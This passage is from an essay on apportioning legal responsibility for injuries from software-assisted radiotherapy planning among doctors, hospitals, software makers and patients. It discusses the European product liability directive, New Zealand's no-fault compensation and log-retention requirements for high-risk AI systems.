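A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each party could have prevented. The doctor should answer for choosing an unsuitable plan from those on the screen and for failing to discuss the choice with the patient. The hospital should answer for poor training, impossible workloads and the limits it set. The maker should answer for wrong estimates and for options its software should have found but missed. The patient should not have to work out these shares before being paid. The new European directive partly achieves this by letting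 him claim full compensation from the maker of a defective product. New Zealand goes further by compensating people for treatment injuries without requiring them to prove fault, although this gives makers less financial reason to avoid bad designs.

Any such division requires evidence of which plans the software computed, discarded and displayed. Article 26 will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise, but bowel injuries from radiotherapy can appear years after treatment. Hospitals normally keep the plan they used much longer than that, but if they delete the discarded ones, the surviving records may show only which plan the doctor picked.
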